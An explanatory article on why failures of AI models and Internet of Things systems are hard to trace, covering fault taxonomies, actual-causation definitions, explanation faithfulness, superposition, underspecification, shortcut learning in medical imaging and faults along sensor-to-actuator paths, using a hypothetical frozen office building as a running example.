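# Why failures of AI and Internet of Things systems are hard to explain, and what explainable AI research has done about it

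## What does it mean to explain why a system failed?

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of networked physical devices that sense and often act on their surroundings, usually together with remote software. In most IoT systems, a sensor turns a physical quantity, such as temperature, into a number. A gateway collects the numbers from nearby sensors and sends them over the internet to the cloud, which is software running on remote servers. That software determines the response, and an actuator, such as a valve, motor or lock, carries it out physically.

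That software often includes a trained model, which gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules that programmers write by hand. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples. A neural network is a trained model built from layers of simple arithmetic units, each of which adds up weighted inputs, transforms the sum and passes it on. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of text. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, for example to search files or run code. The numbers inside a network have no labels, so engineers cannot simply read the reason for an output from its parts. Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that let people understand why an AI system produced an output.

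In a hypothetical office building with hot-water heating, temperature sensors send a reading every minute to a gateway in the basement, which forwards it to a cloud server. A neural network on the server predicts how much heat the building will need over the next hour. A policy, here a fixed rule that an engineer wrote, closes the main heating valve whenever predicted demand falls below a threshold. The valve closes at ten past six on a freezing Sunday evening. By Monday morning the offices are at 7 °C, and a pipe in the roof space has frozen and burst.

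### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, though everyday speech often doesn't. The usual definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which tried to set out what specialists in reliability and security could agree on. A failure occurs when the service that a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state, internal or externally visible, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Suppose a top-floor sensor has drifted out of calibration and reports 24 °C in a room at 15 °C, so the system forecasts low heating demand and keeps the valve closed. The drift is the fault, the false reading in the server's memory and the resulting forecast are errors, and the closed valve is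 the failure.

Faults, errors and failures form a chain, because one component's failure is the next component's fault. When a sensor sends out a false number, the sensor has failed, and that number is an external fault for the gateway that receives it. But some faults lie dormant for years, and some errors never cause a failure, perhaps because a later reading overwrites them.

The word "adjudged" is apt because deciding where the chain begins is partly a matter of judgement. The drifted sensor, the technician who skipped its calibration and the manager who cut the maintenance budget could each be called the starting point. Avižienis and colleagues count a service as failed if it breaks its specification or if the specification described the system's purpose badly. The second condition matters for trained models, because a network can predict exactly as it was trained to and still let the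 building freeze if its training examples included no icy weekend. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) lists poor data, flawed model design and flawed algorithms among the faults of AI systems.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, warns that the three terms have no consistent meaning across standards. The paper adopts a usage from a software engineering standard in which an error, which can be a human mistake, comes first, and a fault is its manifestation. Readers comparing incident reports need to check which order each writer uses.

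### The model's output and the system's failure

Explaining a model's output may not explain why the system failed, because the model is only one component in a system that runs from the sensor to the valve. In the building, an investigator might correctly establish that the network predicted low demand because the top-floor reading was 24 °C. The prediction was sensible, since a building at 24 °C needs little heat, but this does not explain why a room at 15 °C produced that reading.

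The failure could also have had a different cause. The forecast might have been right and the threshold wrong. Or both might have been right for Saturday afternoon, when the server issued the command, but the gateway delayed it by a day. In that case, even a thorough study of the model would not reveal the cause.

Georgiades (2026) makes the same distinction in *IoXT*, a proposal for building explanation into connected devices from the start. His system-level questions include which sensors informed an action, whether their readings arrived late or changed on the way, which versions of the model and policy were active, and which actuator executed the command. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents. It examines whether a model read the available evidence correctly in a single decision, not which step or agent caused a whole task to fail.

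### Different people need different answers

The building's engineer wants to know whether to replace the sensor, reject implausible readings, or move the threshold. To decide, she would like to reproduce the failure on a test bench. An office worker who arrives on Monday to a cold desk wants a sentence or two on what happened and whether the heating will be reliable tonight. An accident investigator needs the full sequence of events with times, including faults that contributed but were not decisive, and why no alarm went off. A court asks the narrower question of whether a particular party's act or omission caused the damage, and whether that party should be held responsible.

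Each of them needs a different explanation, not a simplified version of another's. *Causes and Explanations*, a two-part paper by Halpern and Pearl (2005), makes this dependence on the asker part of its definition. It defines an explanation as a fact that the asker does not yet know for certain and that, if true, would be an actual cause of the outcome, whatever else the asker is unsure about. Its example, borrowed from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, is a man with lung cancer who worked for years in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who already knows his work history needs to hear about the link between asbestos and cancer, while someone who knows the link needs to hear about the job. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) develops the idea by adding a speaker, who chooses what to convey to a particular listener.

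Georgiades argues that the views for engineers, end users and auditors should all derive from one faithful underlying trace, the time-ordered record of what each part received, did and returned. He also notes that a trace can show that a part was involved in an incident without showing that it caused it. In his example, a valve closes before an incident, and the trace identifies the three sensor readings behind the command. If one of those sensors later proves faulty, that still does not show that it caused the incident.

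### The but-for test and its repair

The obvious way to test whether something caused an outcome is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without it. If the valve would not have closed without the false reading, the false reading is a cause. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) describes this as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, in which one party seeks compensation for harm. The test works well when a failure comes from one fault, but Avižienis and colleagues note that system failures often turn out, on later examination, to stem from several coexisting faults.

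Suppose that two top-floor sensors had drifted, and that either false reading was enough to push the forecast below the threshold. Write S₁ = 1 if the first sensor's reading is falsely high and 0 if it is correct, and likewise S₂ for the second. Write V = 1 if the valve closes. Then

V = max(S₁, S₂).

On the Sunday evening, S₁, S₂ and V all equalled 1. The valve would still have closed if either sensor alone had been correct, since V would have been max(0, 1) = 1 with the first corrected and max(1, 0) = 1 with the second. Neither fault passes the test, so the valve seems to have closed for no reason, and each sensor's maker could blame the other sensor.

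In the first part of *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2005) repair the test by applying it under a contingency, which means after setting some other variable to a chosen value. If S₂ is set to 0, the equation reduces to V = S₁, so V depends only on the first fault, which therefore counts as an actual cause. Setting S₁ to 0 instead shows that the second fault is an actual cause too. The definition also requires that the cause and the outcome both really happened, and that the cause contains nothing superfluous.

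The hard part is limiting which contingencies count, because if any were allowed, events that played no part in the failure would count as causes. Suppose the first false reading closes the valve at 18:10 and the second arrives a minute later, when the valve is already shut. Again, neither reading passes the but-for test, but here most people would blame the first sensor alone. To capture this, the model needs variables for the intermediate events: C₁ for a closure triggered by the first reading, and C₂ for one triggered by the second, which can occur only if C₁ has not. In this example, C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 0.

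*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) proposes the simplest rule for such cases, which is that an investigator may freeze other variables only at the values they actually had. If the investigator freezes C₂ at 0 and corrects the first sensor, the valve stays open, so the first fault is a cause. No freezing of this kind makes the second fault a cause. This stricter rule also changes the result in the original two-sensor case, because the investigator can no longer treat the second sensor as healthy. The two faults together are then the cause, and each is only part of it.

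| Situation | But-for test | Halpern and Pearl | Halpern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either fault is enough | Neither is a cause | Each is a cause | The pair is the cause, each fault a part |
| Both faults are needed | Each is a cause | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| The first fault acts before the second can | Neither is a cause | Only the first | Only the first |

The same reasoning helps explain decisions made by software alone. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects all women outright. Alice, who has bad credit, is refused. She would still have been refused if she had been a man, because she would have failed the credit check, or if her credit had been good, because the bank would not have checked it. Neither her gender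 nor her credit therefore passes the but-for test. But if we hold fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check, she would have been accepted as a man, so her gender is the cause.

*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern–Pearl definitions by far the most influential accounts of causation, but also counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and aims only to show that his is useful. What counts as a cause also depends on which variables the investigator includes in the causal model. If the model has no variable for the gateway, it can't identify the gateway as a cause. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence as a strength because it shifts the dispute to which model better describes the world, which is what people already argue about in court.

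The two-sensor case also makes it harder to find a root cause, the earliest fault or decision whose correction would have prevented the failure. Neither sensor meets this but-for test, because correcting one would have left the other to shut off the heat. If one bad calibration file made both sensors misread, the file qualifies. If the sensors drifted independently, investigators have to look elsewhere, perhaps at the decision to let a single reading shut off the heat.

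Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, turn this point into practical advice. To reproduce a failure, an engineer needs a smallest set of conditions that is enough to cause it, and either faulty sensor will do. To avoid the failure, she needs a smallest set whose removal stops it, which means both sensors, so finding one set does not identify the other. In their simulation of a car with a neural controller, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough to reproduce a crash. Removing only obstacle 3 did not prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 were also enough to cause it. Removing both 1 and 3 did prevent it, though under their definition a crash counts as prevented even if the car hits something else instead.

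An exact search takes a lot of computation because it has to try combinations of changes, and the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of variables. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an approximate search guided by each variable's degree of responsibility, which is one divided by the size of the smallest set that has to change. Each faulty sensor in the building would score one half. Urbaniak and colleagues replace the exhaustive search with random sampling, which can miss rare dependencies. One approach has to rerun a simulator and the other a fitted causal model, and the owner of a building with a burst pipe may have neither.

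### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the controller also explains its actions, and Sunday's log reads: "Heating paused because sunshine is forecast." The facilities manager finds this convincing, but the network gave the forecast almost no weight and responded to the false 24 °C. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and the one in the log is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this combination may be the worst case when the stakes are high, as when a judge relies on a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

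People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because if they understood the model well enough to do that, they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model had done. Unfaithful explanations are more dangerous after a failure, because the true reason for a wrong output may well be a bad one, and a method designed to satisfy readers will tend to hide it.

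*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a proper check must be capable of refuting the explanation. The log entry is easy to check in this way by replacing the sunny forecast with an overcast one and running the network again. If predicted demand does not change, the explanation is wrong. This works because the log entry makes a definite claim, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that faithfulness can only be assessed against such a claim. Most explanations make less definite claims. Nobody observes a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect measures with differing assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the conclusions can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation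 will ever be strictly faithful, since each is an approximation that loses information, and they propose asking whether it is faithful enough for its purpose.

Explanations also differ in scope. An explanation can cover a single output, such as why the network predicted low demand at ten past six on Sunday, or the whole model, such as how predicted demand generally responds to indoor temperature, outdoor temperature and the time of day. Halpern draws a similar distinction between the claim that smoking causes lung cancer and the claim that one man's smoking gave him cancer last year. An investigator might learn from an explanation of the whole model that predicted demand falls as indoor readings rise, but still not know which reading mattered on Sunday. Explaining Sunday's output could identify that reading, but would not show whether the network relies as heavily on a single sensor on other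 winter nights.

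## Why can the people who built an AI model not say why it gave an answer?

After the pipe bursts, the building's owner asks the software supplier why the network forecast low demand. The supplier may refuse to answer, may give an answer the owner cannot follow, or may not know. A system is opaque when its parts do not reveal the reasons for its outputs. Sociologist Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes these three cases, tracing opacity to deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical literacy, and the scale and nature of learned models.

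Explanation methods mainly address the opacity that comes from scale and from learning. They cannot make a company disclose its secrets, and most need at least permission to run the model. They can help a reader without technical training if someone who knows the result puts it into plain words. The model's builders have full access and the training to use it, so their difficulty in explaining its answers doesn't come from secrecy or a lack of technical knowledge.

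### Learned numbers instead of written rules

The policy that closes the heating valve is a line of code, so an engineer who suspects it can read the threshold and decide whether it is too high. The network that made the forecast has no such line to check, because its forecasts come from numerical weights that were set during training rather than chosen by a person.

The engineer can still see every weight and repeat each multiplication from Sunday evening to get the same bad forecast, but she cannot find in the arithmetic a reason such as "the network relies too heavily on the top floor". Any such reliance would be spread over many weights, each of which also affects the forecasts for other nights. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used a network with 6,963,081 adjustable numbers and noted that having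 so many makes it hard to identify what drives a prediction.

Developers of much larger models report the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that the company's model Claude learned in training as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain such mechanisms fully. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has shifted its main effort to work that could benefit safety sooner, including methods that read a model's internal activity.

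### One unit, many concepts

It is hard to make sense of the weights by finding out what each unit responds to, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a unit that may respond to city names, date formats, programming code and proper names, depending on the context. If instead one unit responded only to weekends and another only to high indoor readings, an investigator could check which of them was active on Sunday.

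The usual explanation is superposition. A network may represent more features, meaning properties of the input, than it has units. It does this by giving each feature a direction in the space of its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, instead of a unit of its own. Three features can share two units if their directions are 120° apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), f₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

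An investigator can measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the two results, and treating a negative total as zero. If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the three measurements are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are present together, the activations add up to (1/2, √3/2), and each of those features measures 1/2, half its true strength. Researchers call this error interference. The arrangement therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Because all three features change the first unit's value, an investigator who looks at that unit alone can't tell which of them was present.

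A large network has room to represent features as many directions that are almost at right angles, which keeps interference between them low. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) suggests that the gain in capacity may outweigh the interference that remains. Superposition is still a hypothesis about real networks, though a well-supported one. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied it in small artificial networks. The paper notes that many real networks also have units with several unrelated meanings, but treats it as much less certain that the geometry is the same in real networks. Rare features are likely candidates for sharing units, which is a problem for anyone investigating a failure that arose in rare conditions.

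### Inputs that act together

Even an investigator who knows which inputs mattered may be unable to say how much each contributed. Suppose the network normally forecasts a demand of 100 kW on a winter weekday evening, and the policy closes the valve below 50 kW. Write H = 1 if an indoor reading is high and W = 1 if it is the weekend, and suppose the forecast is

D = 100 − 10H − 10W − 60HW.

A high reading on a weekday lowers the forecast from 100 kW to 90 kW, and so does a normal reading on a weekend. A high reading on a weekend lowers it to 20 kW, and the valve closes. How much of this 80 kW drop is due to the high reading depends on which case the calculation starts from. Adding a high reading to an ordinary weekday removes 10 kW, while correcting the high reading on the weekend restores 70 kW. Both calculations are right. They differ because 60 kW of the drop occurs only when the two inputs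 are combined, and any way of dividing that amount between them is a convention.

A trained network can contain a vast number of such combinations. Zech and colleagues reduced their X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels, which still leaves 50,176 pixels and about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels. Simple tasks can involve interactions too. Anthropic found that when Claude adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the approximate sum while another computes its last digit, and the answer depends on both.

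### Many models fit the same data

Even if the engineers could read the network perfectly and found that it relied on the top-floor sensor, they might still struggle to say why it had learned that rule, because another rule could have fitted the data just as well. The statistician Leo Breiman brought this problem into modelling in 2001 as the Rashomon effect. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) traces the name to Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes a definition of the effect in which there is "often a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error rate. That paper finds the effect in a wide variety of datasets. It also argues that simple models often match complicated ones on tables of noisy data, which is part of the case for readable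 models.

The heating network could have learned either of two rules. Rule A forecasts low demand when the indoor reading is at least 20 °C, and Rule B does so when the outdoor reading is at least 10 °C. In the supplier's data, the building was warm inside whenever the weather was mild.

| Case | Indoor reading | Outdoor reading | True demand | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 22 °C | 14 °C | Low | Low | Low |
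| Training | 21 °C | 11 °C | Low | Low | Low |
| Training | 18 °C | 3 °C | High | High | High |
| Training | 17 °C | −2 °C | High | High | High |
| Test before release | 21 °C | 12 °C | Low | Low | Low |
| After release: indoor sensor has drifted | 24 °C | −5 °C | High | **Low** | High |
| After release: boiler off for a week of repairs | 14 °C | 12 °C | High | High | **Low** |

Both rules score 100% before release. More test cases from the same winters would not distinguish them, because the indoor and outdoor readings would still agree. After release, Rule A fails when the sensor drifts, and Rule B fails after the repairs. The supplier's test report is accurate, but nobody can tell from it which of these failures to expect.

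In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples of the same kind kept back from training. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days a person is infectious, D. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so only that difference can be estimated from early case counts. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also if β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%.

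The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. The classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones. Ten models for detecting eye disease, which also differed only in their random starting values, varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) extends the point to time-series models, the kind that forecast from past sensor readings.

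An AI model's decision may depend partly on an arbitrary choice made during training. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a loan that an equally accurate model would have approved. An explanation could describe exactly how the first model reached its decision and still not justify the refusal.

### The X-ray models that recognised the hospital

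A model can also learn a rule that scores higher on the test data than the intended rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions.

The chest X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, now eight years old, is a well-documented case. The researchers collected 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia, using images from the NIH and Mount Sinai, then tested it on new images from both and on images from Indiana. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The neural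 network scored 0.931 on the new images from the NIH and Mount Sinai and 0.815 on those from Indiana.

Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, using no other information, gave an AUC of 0.861. A second network, trained to recognise the hospital, identified it correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from each site.

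The hospital was recognisable, but this does not prove that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each site. Every set had the same overall rate of pneumonia, but the cases were split differently between the sites.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from these two sites | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
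| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly an image's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored at the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it scored in Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used a shortcut, but the Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. Networks trained at a single site also did about as well in Indiana as at their own site.

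The researchers could not identify every feature that revealed which hospital an image came from. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. A network also distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency-department scans from its ward scans without a mistake. The team had to look through the images by hand to notice that the emergency department's scans were stored with black and white reversed.

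D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such cases from underspecification. Rules A and B score the same on the supplier's test, so training might return the better one. But in the pooled X-ray data the shortcut raises the score, so a procedure that selects for the score will favour it.

Newer medical models have the same weakness. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten models that analyse tissue slides. The models' internal representations revealed which medical centre a slide came from more accurately than the type of cancer it showed, and errors in classifying cancers came from confusing slides with others from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) later compared 20 such models and found none fully robust. *RoentMod* (2025) added artificial signs of one condition to disease-free X-rays, which shifted the predictions for unrelated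 conditions in every model tested.

Current systems that answer questions about images can also be right without using the image properly. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, put 2,548 yes-or-no questions to eight systems with downloadable weights. They then kept the question the same but swapped in another patient's X-ray, for which the correct answer was the opposite. Four systems responded to the image but still kept about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong. Another system answered yes to everything. A language model that received only the text of the questions scored 55.3%, higher than two systems that had the X-rays.

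*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in leading commercial models. Four of them, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept 70–80% of their benchmark accuracy on average when the researchers removed the images. The models may still use an image when they have one, but because many of the questions can be answered without it, a high score is weak evidence of what an answer was based on.

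### When nobody has written down what counts as correct

All of this assumes that everyone agrees the output was wrong. For ordinary software, a specification usually settles this, but a trained model often has only examples and a target score. As D'Amour and colleagues point out, testing on held-out data supports a guarantee about average performance on similar data. It doesn't guarantee that the model will be right in a particular case. If the heating network met its target of being right 95% of the time, Sunday's forecast was one of the errors the target allowed.

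The examples also may not show which answer is correct. Zech and colleagues report that their labelling software counted a Mount Sinai image as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sites used. Radiologists also differ in how readily they mention it. Flagging a doubtful image could therefore count as correct at one hospital and wrong at another. An X-ray cannot establish pneumonia by itself, since the diagnosis also depends on the patient's symptoms.

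In other cases the labels are clear but the model's purpose is not. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is visible on an X-ray. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 in images with drains and 0.770 in images without. In the newer model they studied, the two AUCs were closer, at 0.840 and 0.812. They urge caution about their results, partly because three of five images they inspected showed a drain but were labelled as having none. A model that relies on drains might be good enough for sorting an archive of old X-rays. In an emergency department, it would miss patients who have not yet been treated, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

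D'Amour and colleagues recommend writing down the required behaviour as a "contract" specific enough that a test can show whether a system breaks it. For the heating system, the contract might be that no single indoor reading may shut off the heat when it is freezing outside. A tester could check this before release by feeding in one false reading, and Rule A would fail. Without a contract, the supplier can say that the network met its accuracy target all winter, and the owner can reply that a heating system should not let the pipes freeze. However, a contract covers only the conditions that somebody thought of, and nobody at Mount Sinai had thought of reversed scans.

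## Why do connected devices make a failure harder to trace?

A heating model that passes every test its supplier can think of may still leave a building cold, because the model is one stage on a path that begins with the air in a room and ends with a valve. Georgiades writes the path as

eₜ –S→ xₜ –Nₜ→ zₜ –Mₜ→ ŷₜ –Πₜ→ aₜ –Aₜ→ eₜ₊Δ

The subscript t marks the time, here ten past six on Sunday. The environment, eₜ, is the true state of the rooms, the pipes and the weather. Sensing, S, turns it into readings, xₜ. Nₜ is everything that happens to those readings in the gateway and on the internet, and zₜ is what reaches the model. The model in use at that moment, Mₜ, turns zₜ into a demand forecast, ŷₜ. The policy, Πₜ, compares the forecast with the threshold and issues a command, aₜ. The state of the valve, Aₜ, determines what the command does physically, and eₜ₊Δ is the state of the building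 after a delay Δ, once the radiators have cooled.

Something can go wrong at each stage without setting off an alarm.

| Stage | Example of an unseen fault in the building |
|---|---|
| Sensing, S | A sensor drifts, or someone puts a fan heater beside it |
| Communication and preprocessing, Nₜ | Readings arrive late, twice, in the wrong order or not at all, or their unit changes |
| Model, Mₜ | The supplier installs a new version that responds differently to the same readings |
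| Policy, Πₜ | An engineer raises the threshold for another building and the change applies to this one too |
| Actuator, Aₜ | The valve's motor jams, so a command to open has no effect |

Faults in Nₜ are easy to overlook because the numbers still look like temperatures. If a replacement outdoor sensor reports in Fahrenheit, −10 °C arrives as 14, and a model that expects Celsius processes it as 14 °C. If nine rooms are at 21 °C and one is at 3 °C, a gateway that forwards only the average reports 19.2 °C. If messages stop arriving and the server keeps using the last one, the room's temperature appears constant. Georgiades points out that two inputs can have almost the same value but differ in reliability.

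An investigator who had a record from every point on the path could find the fault by comparing neighbouring values. If the outdoor temperature was −10 at the sensor and 14 at the model, the fault would lie between them. With only a forecast of low demand and a command to close the valve, she couldn't tell whether the cause was a drifted sensor, a change of unit or a stale message. Even a recorded command is weak evidence of what the valve did, because an entry that reads "open valve, 20:00" shows that the server sent the command, but the valve may have stayed shut.

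### Why it is hard to work backwards

In many connected systems the end of the path feeds into its beginning. Georgiades illustrates this with a fan that cools the air its own sensor measures, and the same two equations describe a heating valve:

vₜ = Πₜ(Mₜ(Nₜ(Tₜ)), Cₜ)

Tₜ₊Δ = F(Tₜ, vₜ, dₜ)

Tₜ is the temperature reading, vₜ is the valve setting, Cₜ is any other context the policy uses, such as office hours, and dₜ is an outside disturbance, such as an open window. F stands for the building's physics. In the first equation, the valve setting depends on the temperature, and in the second, the next temperature depends on the valve setting. The closed valve therefore caused Sunday night's falling temperatures, but a table of readings and valve positions lists them alongside readings that caused the valve settings.

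Feedback can also hide a fault completely from the log. Suppose a simple controller is set to hold a room at 20 °C and its only sensor reads 2 °C too high. The controller heats the room until the sensor reads 20 °C, when the air is actually at 18 °C. The log shows a steady 20 °C all winter, and the only sign of the fault is that people in the room feel cold.

Failures also become harder to trace over time because the system may change after it fails. By Monday afternoon, a technician may have recalibrated the sensor, somebody may have restarted the gateway and cleared its memory, and the supplier may have retrained the model. Rerunning Sunday's readings through the retrained model would test a different system from the one that failed. Georgiades therefore treats the timestamp as part of the explanation. Timestamps can also mislead. If the valve's clock runs 90 seconds behind the server's,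 the combined log can show the valve closing before the command to close it was sent.

Different companies may own the parts of a connected system. If one made the sensor, another runs the gateway and a third supplies the model, each has records of its own part of the system and a reason to stop investigating once that part appears to work. The sensor maker can show that the sensor correctly sent −10 °C as 14 °F, and the model's supplier can show that 14 is a valid input. Both are right, because the mistake is an assumption about units that neither company was responsible for checking.

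Some of the evidence may never have existed. Georgiades argues that if nobody recorded which sensor produced a value, or which version of the model used it, no one can restore that link with certainty after an accident. He therefore calls for building explanation in from the start. These difficulties make each other worse. A missing record matters less if an engineer can rerun the system as it was, but she can't do that if another company has since changed its part.

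### Two correct rules, one wrong result

A failure can also occur when every component works and every rule does what its author wanted. Many smart homes use trigger-action programming, in which people automate devices by writing rules of the form "if this happens, do that". Suppose the office building has two such rules:

- When a room rises above 23 °C, open the roof vent.
- While the roof vent is open, keep the heating off.

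One rule prevents stuffy rooms, and the other prevents the building from wasting heat through an open vent. On a sunny Saturday afternoon in winter, the top floor reaches 24 °C and the vent opens, so the heating goes off. The sun sets, the temperature outside falls to −5 °C, and the vent stays open because neither rule closes it. By morning the pipes have frozen. Either rule alone would have done no harm beyond a higher heating bill.

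The two rules never exchange a message. The position of a physical vent connects them, so an engineer who reads the heating software will not find the vent rule there. The heating log correctly records that the heating shut down because the vent was open, and the vent log correctly records that the vent opened because the room was warm. If the products come from different makers, it's possible that nobody has both logs.

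Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, describe ten classes of mistake in trigger-action rules, including the "missing reversal", in which nothing undoes an action. They showed sets of rules to 153 people online and asked what the devices would do. For most classes, people predicted the behaviour less accurately when the mistake was present. This is partly because a rule's wording can leave unclear whether it refers to an event, such as a room passing 23 °C, or a state, such as a room being above 23 °C. Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, found that people interpreted such rules inconsistently.

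Other conflicts depend on timing. In a smart home, one rule might lock the front door at 22:00 while another unlocks it when a resident's phone comes into range. If she gets home at exactly 22:00, whether the door stays locked all night depends on which command arrives last. A few milliseconds of network delay can reverse the order, so the fault may appear once and never be reproduced.

### What 22 news reports can show

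Companies seldom publish detailed accounts of such failures, so it is difficult to say how common they are. In *Reflecting on Recurring Failures in IoT Development*, Anandayuvaraj and Davis (2022) used news articles because the usual sources for studies of engineering failures, such as lawsuits and government investigations, still offered little on connected devices. They searched *The New York Times* and *WIRED* for articles published from January 2015 to October 2021. From 570 results they kept 22 articles, each about a different failure. They identified one to three faults behind each failure, chose one as primary, and classified it by where in the system it arose.

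Of the 22 failures, eight involved cars, six involved infrastructure such as water plants and an oil pipeline, four involved consumer products, two involved health monitors and two involved aerospace. The primary fault lay in the application in nine cases and in network connectivity in seven. Fourteen failures had more than one source. Half involved security, often because remote access was poorly protected. In several fatal crashes, the car's software failed to recognise an obstacle and the system meant to keep the driver attentive was also ineffective.

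Some of the cases closely resemble the faults on Georgiades's path. In 2016 a faulty software update drained the batteries of a smart thermostat and let the temperature fall. In 2019 a baby monitor and a diabetes monitor lost the connection between device, server and phone app. This gave their users a false sense of safety, because they could not tell a missing alert from the absence of a problem.

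The study is better evidence of how connected systems can fail than of how often each kind of failure happens. Anandayuvaraj and Davis acknowledge that journalists may dramatise events, that editors choose which ones to cover, and that a single researcher classified the reports. Their search terms included "autonomous" and "cyber security fail", which probably partly explains why self-driving cars and hacking appear so often. News coverage also favours failures that someone has at least partly explained. A heating system that fails for one night and then recovers is unlikely to reach a newspaper, so the sample can't show what share of failures remain unexplained.

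### The Amazon Web Services outage

A company that owns every relevant component can explain a failure in much more detail. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, disrupted services that depended on its data centres in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* traces the fault to two pieces of software that updated the same record at the wrong moment.

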